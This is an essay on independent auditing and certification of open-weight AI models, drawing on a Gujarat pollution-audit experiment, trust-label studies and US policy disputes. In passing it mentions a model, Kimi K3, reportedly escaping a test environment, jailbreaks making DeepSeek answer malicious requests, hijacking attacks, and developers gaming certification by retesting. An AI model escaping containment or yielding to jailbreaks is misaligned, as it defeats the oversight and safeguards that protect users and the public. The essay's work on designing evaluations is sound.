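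- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, on a scale from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, but back-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

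Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Many audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

Under the old system, about 84% of audit readings were within the limit but only 56% of back-checks were, so at most two-thirds of the reported passes could have been genuine. The new system raised that maximum to roughly 92%.

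The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research centre. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom.

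The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing more work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

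### How far it carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same when an AI developer hires its own evaluator. Open weights make back-checks easier, however. In Gujarat the engineers usually arrived about ten days after the auditor, when emissions might have changed, whereas a second laboratory can test exactly the same copy of Heron a year later.

But accuracy is harder to define for AI evaluations. Two honest laboratories can get different scores because they set up the model differently, and one may find an attack that the other misses. If the back-check misses an attack that the first laboratory found, the first laboratory would lose a bonus for agreement despite doing better work. A scheme should instead ask the second laboratory to rerun the attack, and reward the first if the result can be reproduced.

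Random assignment also needs a large pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations testing frontier AI for safety employed only a few hundred people in total. If only three laboratories can test a model for biological risks, and one of them advises the model's developer, only two are left to choose between at random.

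The effect on the plants is the least likely to carry over. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the study in the year before the study began. A voluntary certifier has no such power over an AI developer, let alone over everyone who has downloaded the weights. More honest evaluation would give buyers more accurate information about Heron, but might not lead its developer to make it safer.

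### What the remedies cost

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund much like Gujarat's. Companies would pay a compulsory fee, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings, and set money aside for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

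Such a fund needs a law to make companies pay, and that law would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Heron's developer may be abroad and earn nothing from downloads, and the volunteers who quantize it have no budget. Hosts and large buyers could contribute instead. Brundage and colleagues also suggest insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. But insurers focus on the losses they cover, so they would have little reason to investigate what criminals might do with Heron.

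Accreditation can exclude incompetent evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues say neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. A California law passed in September 2026 creates an official designation for evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, though it doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

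Gujarat's auditors were officially certified too, so accreditors should check an evaluator's work as well as its qualifications. They could slip a model with a known backdoor or weakness into a laboratory's normal work and see whether the laboratory reported it. These checks take time and money, and if the requirements are too heavy, only large firms will be able to meet them.

Back-checking a fifth of evaluations would add about a fifth to the cost of testing if each repeat cost as much as the original. The checkers must also be independent, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might start colluding with auditors over time. Choosing some cases at random would make checks harder to predict, and choosing others in response to complaints would direct effort to the most likely problems.

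Publishing the methods and pass rules lets anyone with suitable computers repeat the open part of a test, and it has few drawbacks beyond the risk of gaming. Competitors have a strong incentive to expose an undeserved pass, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, but no incentive to confirm a deserved one. Few people will repeat a dull test of a minor model for free, so paid back-checks are still needed.

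### Expiry and retesting

Security results can go out of date quickly. Suppose people discover working attacks on models like Heron at random, one every six months on average. The chance that none has appeared after *t* months is e^(−*t*/6), which is 61% after three months and 14% after a year. After three years, the usual life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it is 0.2%.

The parts of a certificate should therefore expire at different times. A result on exam questions remains true of the same files and settings, although the questions may become less relevant. A result on hijacking might be valid for three months. Desai describes a certification for AI agents, AIUC-1, that already includes quarterly retesting.

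A certifier should also retest when someone publishes an important new attack. Until then, it could flag the certificate as under review, as Brundage and colleagues suggest doing when conditions change. A certifier that has kept the files and set-up can run the new attack on every certified model within days. Each retest costs money, so the original fee should cover a stated number of them.

NTIA cites a comment that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system later behaves in particular settings. A hospital that sees Heron fail should therefore be able to report the failure and ask for a retest.

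### Appeals

A developer should be able to correct factual errors in a report and ask an independent panel to review a failure. The panel can rerun the disputed tests on the same files.

But repeated attempts can let a model pass by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its developer can request new tests and count only the best result, the chance of at least one test without a failure rises to about 40% after ten tests. The panel should therefore combine the results of all valid tests, and discard an earlier test only if it finds a specific fault in how the laboratory ran it.

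Developers will appeal against wrong failures but never against wrong passes, so if only they can appeal, the scheme will become more lenient over time. Users and outside researchers should be able to challenge a pass.

### Withdrawing a certificate

Nobody has a list of Heron's users, so a certifier that withdraws its certificate needs another way to reach them. A public register could list the hash of every certified file, with its status, expiry date and the reason for any withdrawal. Download programs and hosts could check the register automatically, and users could sign up for warnings. A machine with no internet connection would miss a withdrawal, but its software could still warn staff once the expiry date on the certificate had passed.

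Withdrawing a certificate has more effect if other organizations act on it. A health service could require its hospitals to replace a model within 30 days of a withdrawal, and a host could stop offering it. The certifier should also say what users can do in the meantime. If the fault affects only Heron's handling of email, the hospital could disconnect the email and keep using the summaries.

A quantized copy has a different hash from the original model, so searching the register for the copy won't reveal a fault found in the original. The certifier can list known derivatives and warn their users, but it won't know about all of them.

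Publishing the fault also helps attackers find it, and the developer can't repair the copies already in use. A short delay before publishing the details is reasonable if a replacement is nearly ready, but a long delay leaves hospitals relying on a certificate that the certifier knows is wrong.

Withdrawing a certificate does almost nothing to stop deliberate misuse. Someone who downloaded Heron to attack a water company never relied on its certificate and won't delete the model when the certificate is withdrawn.

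## What certificates do to trust, adoption and competition

An experiment in which a label raises stated trust doesn't show that labels change which models people use, or that they lead people to better ones. If a certifier passes Heron, people may say they trust it more but keep using their current model. They may also switch to Heron, which helps them only if it is better than the model they gave up. If the certifier passes bad models about as readily as good ones, any extra trust does harm.

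Researchers have mostly tested AI labels with questionnaires about hypothetical products. The best studies of how certification affects real choices and quality are about websites and restaurants. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of certifying an open-weight model, probably because almost none have been certified.

### Stated trust

In a 2023 survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurance mechanisms, such as accuracy monitoring and independent ethical review. But respondents gave up nothing by approving of extra checks, and KPMG sells such checks.

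Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, measured people's trust in AI before and after they learned of a label. The 302 participants matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. They then read about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated the same systems again, imagining that the systems had received it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones, which are small to medium effects by the usual conventions. Willingness to use the systems rose slightly less.

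However, the study had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after reading about a label, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected, and part of the increase may come from wanting to please them.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to some participants and not to others. Their largest experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, who considered invented systems that screened job applications or recommended music. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the label rated the system's competence and reliability at 5.06 on average, and the others at 4.27. Their intention to use it was 4.04 against 3.40. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, recruited through social media and direct messages, the same label had raised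 the competence rating by 2.6 points. The larger and more representative sample therefore gave a much more modest result.

The comparison group in the large experiment read that their system had not received a certification label. Some of the gap may therefore reflect suspicion of an uncertified system rather than confidence in a certified one.

Other researchers have found no general effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals did not usually change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Each was given a human adviser, an AI adviser with no stated checks, one certified by TÜV (a well-known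 German inspection company), or one with a mathematical proof that it took account of the client's preferences. Average trust in the AI was 3.16 out of 5 with no stated checks, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Differences in wording may explain much of this disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that TÜV had checked the AI's standards and processes, but added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". That caveat is accurate for a process certificate, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would need the same one. The two studies also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a certifier that explains the limits of its certificate will raise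 trust less than one that doesn't, and developers who want a certificate for advertising will prefer the certifier that leaves the limits out.

People also seem to read more into labels than the labels cover. The Swiss label has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, but it doesn't measure how often an AI's answers are right. Median trust still rose in every scenario that Scharowski and colleagues used, including medical diagnosis. Of the 12 people they interviewed about the label, eleven thought its definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.

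More detail on a label raises trust further, even if the detail gives people no real evidence. When de Almeida and colleagues added a list of seven principles of trustworthy AI to a plain label, the competence rating rose by about another half a point. In the investment study, people felt they understood the mathematically verified adviser better than the unchecked one (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5), though few could have followed the proof.

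The finding about issuers matters for open-weight models because they are easily shared across borders. A certificate for GLM-5.2 from a Chinese body may do little to reassure a hospital in Lyon, and one from the US government may do little to reassure users in Beijing. People also differ on whether the issuer matters. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body so that companies couldn't make up their own labels, while another cared mainly that the end result was correct.

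Experience probably soon outweighs any label. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This changed trust far more than the certificate did. Certification may also make people lose more trust when an AI disappoints them. A summary by the company OwnYourAI describes research in which unreliable AI lost more trust if it was certified, because people had expected more of it. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible. A certifier that passed Heron by mistake could also damage trust in every other model with the same certificate.

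### Which models people use

Tausch and colleagues also measured reliance, as distinct from stated trust, by asking participants how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would hand over to an adviser. On average, people gave €51,700 to the unchecked AI, €54,500 to the certified one, €56,000 to the verified one and €59,700 to the human. The differences between the AI advisers were not statistically significant. With about 130 people in each group and widely varying answers, the true effect of certification could plausibly be anything from a €5,000 decrease to a €10,000 increase in the average amount. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect. Participants risked no real money, so it is uncertain how far their answers predict behaviour.

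The closest study of real open models concerns documentation. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. A model card is a page, usually written by the developer, that describes what a model is for, how it was trained and where it falls short. They then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads.

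This suggests that information can affect which models people download. But a card also explains how to run a model, so people may download it more often just because they can now get it to work, which a certificate doesn't help with. The researchers also didn't check whether downloads moved towards better models, and 42 models is a small sample.

There is little good evidence on how companies choose open models. In early 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, interviewed dozens of business leaders and surveyed 70 more. Control over their data and the ability to customise a model mattered far more to them than cost. Open-weight models in general offer both, so these preferences don't explain why a company picks Qwen over Llama. In a more specific case, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in, apparently mainly because the model would do work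 that closed American models restricted.

CAISI's report on DeepSeek in September 2025 is probably an imperfect test of the effect of an unfavourable evaluation. Besides the hijacking results, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Yet according to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. In August 2026 MacCarthy described Chinese open models as widely used by American start-ups and larger companies.

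None of this shows whether the report had an effect. The rise of nearly 1,000% came before the report was published, and NIST attributes the wider growth of Chinese models to the release of DeepSeek's R1. MacCarthy's remark covers all Chinese open models, many of which CAISI had not examined in 2025. Even an exact count of DeepSeek's downloads after September wouldn't show whether the report affected them, because DeepSeek and its competitors kept releasing models.

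For example, if DeepSeek's downloads rose by 20% in the three months after the report but would have risen by 50% without it, the report would have left them a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been. A newspaper could still truthfully write that DeepSeek's popularity had grown despite the government's warning. To estimate the growth without the report, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as open models of similar age and ability that CAISI had not evaluated, and would have to show that their downloads had followed the same trend as DeepSeek's before the report. Separating American users from the rest would also help, since a warning from the US government probably has less influence on users in other countries.

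### Whether people end up with better models

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both people's choices and the results of those choices. The 330 participants spotted skin cancer in photographs, decided on loan applications and detected fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small sum for every right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

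Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw whether each system had scored high or low in an accuracy test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a weak model can do well on a benchmark. The value of a high score therefore depended on how many bad systems there were.

| Bad systems in the market | Chance that a system with a high score was good | Extra right answers in ten rounds when people saw the scores |
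|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores didn't make people use AI more often, but they helped those who did use it choose better systems. This is good news for certification, and it shows why a survey about trust can miss the main benefit. But when nine systems in ten were bad, even an honest score didn't help much.

Another 30 people saw enough information to identify the good systems with certainty, in a market where nine in ten were bad. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time and few people could have matched that. If the hospital's doctors distrust AI or prefer their own judgement, even a perfect certificate for Heron won't fully overcome that.

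These were accuracy labels, not certificates. The researchers labelled every system correctly and for free, whereas real certifiers have to persuade developers to apply and may make mistakes. Evidence on those problems has to come from other markets.

The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites. Using a large set of safety ratings, he found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Differences in which sites applied could explain this, even if the seal made no site worse. Suppose there are 900 good sites and 100 bad ones, and the check is so light that every applicant passes. Well-known good sites have little need for a seal, so only 45 of the 900 good sites apply, while 12 of the 100 bad ones do because they have more to hide. Then 21% of sites with the seal are bad, compared with 9% of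 the others. Edelman's ratings covered matters such as spam and harmful downloads as well as privacy, so a site could have kept its privacy promises and still counted as untrustworthy. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty would still have been misled.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found a much better result in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene when they chose where to eat. Jin and Leslie also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues argued that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began had made the later fall look like an effect of grading. The higher scores may partly reflect generous inspectors, since an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum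 for an A. Still, there is no sign that the worst restaurants were more likely to get an A, whereas Edelman found that a mark of quality went disproportionately to the worst sellers.

| | TRUSTe privacy seal | Los Angeles hygiene grades |
|---|---|---|
| Who received a result | Sites that applied and paid | Every restaurant, through routine inspections |
| What the checker examined | Mainly the site's privacy policy and its own account of its practices | The kitchen |
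| What a bad seller looked like | The same as a site that had never applied | A B or C in the window |
| What customers wanted to know | Whether the site was safe | Whether the food was safe |

Because the two schemes differed in all these ways at once, the studies can't show which difference mattered most, but two facts suggest that the quality of the checks was important. Edelman found that sites with the Better Business Bureau's stricter seal were slightly more trustworthy than average, even though that seal was also voluntary. And in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its yearly recheck in more than 1,000 cases, which TRUSTe settled.

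How people treat unlabelled products also matters. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports a study of 102 people, whose trust in an imaginary smart fridge or voice assistant rose with the level of data protection shown on a three-level label. Before seeing any labels, participants trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with the middle level. A developer with a poor product would therefore do better with no label than with an honest one. This is why a voluntary scheme has trouble exposing bad models, and why the B and C grades in Los Angeles were so useful.

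A certifier of open-weight models could copy the restaurant scheme without waiting for a law. It could download the 200 most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face, test them whether or not their developers apply, and publish every result. The results would be most useful next to the download button, which would require Hugging Face's cooperation. The certifier would also need money from someone other than the developers. Finally, it would need a good appeals process, because a developer that never asked for a test has a strong complaint if its model wrongly gets a C.

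The comparison with restaurants has limits. Erlei and colleagues point out that most evidence on disclosure comes from products that are fairly simple to regulate. An inspector can check whether a fridge is cold enough, and most diners want the same thing from a kitchen, whereas a hospital and a software company want different things from a model.

### How certification could help open models

A hospital that buys a closed model gets a contract, a support line and a company it can sue, but it usually gets none of these with free weights. A certificate could provide some of the missing reassurance, and would probably help a good but little-known developer most. OpenAI's reputation already attracts users to gpt-oss, while Heron's maker has to convince each one separately. This argument is plausible, but it rests on economic theory and experiments with imaginary products, not on sales of certified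 models.

Certificates most clearly affect adoption through government purchasing. Agencies usually can't adopt software until someone has shown that it meets their rules, and a supplier that charges nothing has little reason to do the paperwork. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US agencies, announced that agencies could use Meta's Llama. Because Llama is free, the GSA didn't have to negotiate a price, and its main job was to check that the models met federal requirements. CAISI also has an agreement with the GSA on evaluating AI for federal purchasing.

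Sharing an evaluation also saves money. If 20 agencies each spend $50,000 on testing Heron, the total is $1 million. If one laboratory does a thorough evaluation for $150,000 and each agency spends $10,000 on checking how well the results apply to its own work, the total is $350,000. Small agencies that couldn't have afforded $50,000 could then consider an open model.

A place on an approved list lets a model compete, but agencies may still prefer a closed service that needs no servers of their own. The evaluator also has to test models that agencies might realistically buy. CAISI has concentrated on Chinese models, which American agencies are unlikely to adopt whatever their scores. Its agreement with the GSA will therefore help open models mainly if it starts to evaluate American ones as thoroughly.

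### How it could hurt them

Fees are the most obvious burden. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk AI system priced at about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. These estimates are for finished products and predate today's language models. Hiring two specialists to attack a model for weeks would probably cost much more than €7,500.

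Such costs are largely fixed, so they matter less to a big company. A €100,000 evaluation costs one cent per user for a model with ten million users and €100 per user for a model with a thousand. A developer of closed models can add the cost to its prices, but one that gives its weights away has no price to raise. If every file needed its own paid certificate, most derivatives would stay uncertified. A scheme can reduce the problem by charging according to revenue, as Fairly Trained does.

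A developer without a certificate may lose users, even if its model is good. De Almeida and colleagues had each participant judge two systems. On the scale from 1 to 7, people who had just seen a certified system rated an uncertified one 0.3 points lower for competence than people who had seen no certified system. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower. The uncertified systems were the same in both groups. These effects are small, and participants were told explicitly that the system had no label, which a download page would rarely mention. But a testing queue of several months would put small developers at this disadvantage through no fault of their own.

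Delay also does direct harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot released its weights. A 30-day review required only for open models would have widened that gap to 94 days, while one required only for closed models would have narrowed it to 34. Requiring the review for both would have left the gap at 64 days, but everyone would have received new models a month later.

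Large companies also learn first what the tests require. In August 2026 the White House previewed its framework for reviewing advanced models to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal. Axios reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that companies without an invitation did not know what it contained. During a review, the models were to stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who had access. A large laboratory already has much of this in place, but a small one might have to build it and can't start until it knows the rules.

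A government can also use evaluation against foreign competitors. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek report quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praising a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that American AI dominates. The announcement lists adoption, along with security and performance, as an area where DeepSeek lags, but low adoption gives a buyer no reason to think that a model is unsafe. Covering adoption was part of CAISI's job, since its instructions include assessing the state of international AI competition, but a certifier with that job will have trouble convincing Chinese developers that it is neutral.

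CAISI also reported that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks at 35% lower cost on average, which is useful for buyers who assume that an open Chinese model must be cheaper. The figure covers only that American model and might not hold for a company that runs the weights on its own machines.

### Should open models be exempt?

All these effects came up in the dispute over the White House framework, which excluded open models when officials presented it in August 2026. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Both were reacting after some officials suggested that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the use of a closed model's answers to train a competitor.

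The case for an exemption is mainly about competition. Open models let small companies adapt AI to specialised uses without depending on a large provider. A review that costs the same for everyone would be hardest on the developers with the least money, and unpublished criteria would make it hard for them to plan. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told The Daily Signal that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box". Supporters can also point out that officials had already talked about restricting Chinese models for commercial reasons, so a safety review might become a convenient way to do it.

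Nvidia has reasons to support open models, since it is a leading American developer of them and sells the processors that run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries and President Trump in the week before the framework's presentation. Makers of closed models would gain if their open rivals faced the same costs and delays. Neither interest makes the arguments wrong, but it would be naive to treat either side as a neutral defender of competition or safety.

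MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far in winning an exemption from review. MacCarthy argues that unmodified open models can misbehave too, citing cybersecurity researchers who say Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. An exemption would also undercut MacCarthy's proposal to win China's cooperation by offering access to the American market.

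The exemption could distort competition too. A company with a borderline model could avoid a month's delay by publishing the weights. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about export controls or some other intervention. If that is right, closed developers can't avoid the delay by declining to take part.

An exemption might not even help open models win over cautious buyers. Once the government has reviewed the main closed models, a hospital's lawyers may ask why nobody has reviewed Heron. The experiment by de Almeida and colleagues suggests that people trust an uncertified system a little less after seeing a certified one. A purchasing department that has to justify its decision may react more strongly than the participants did.

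The concern for small companies is easier to address than the dispute suggests. According to Axios, the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. If a review covered open and closed models above the same published capability level, it would therefore affect only a few open developers, most of them large or well funded. The government could pay for the tests, as it already does for CAISI's assessments, so developers would lose time but not money.

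According to The Daily Signal, officials told the companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models. If the criteria were secret, small developers would bear the costs of a review they couldn't prepare for, and buyers could learn little from a pass because they wouldn't know what the government had tested.
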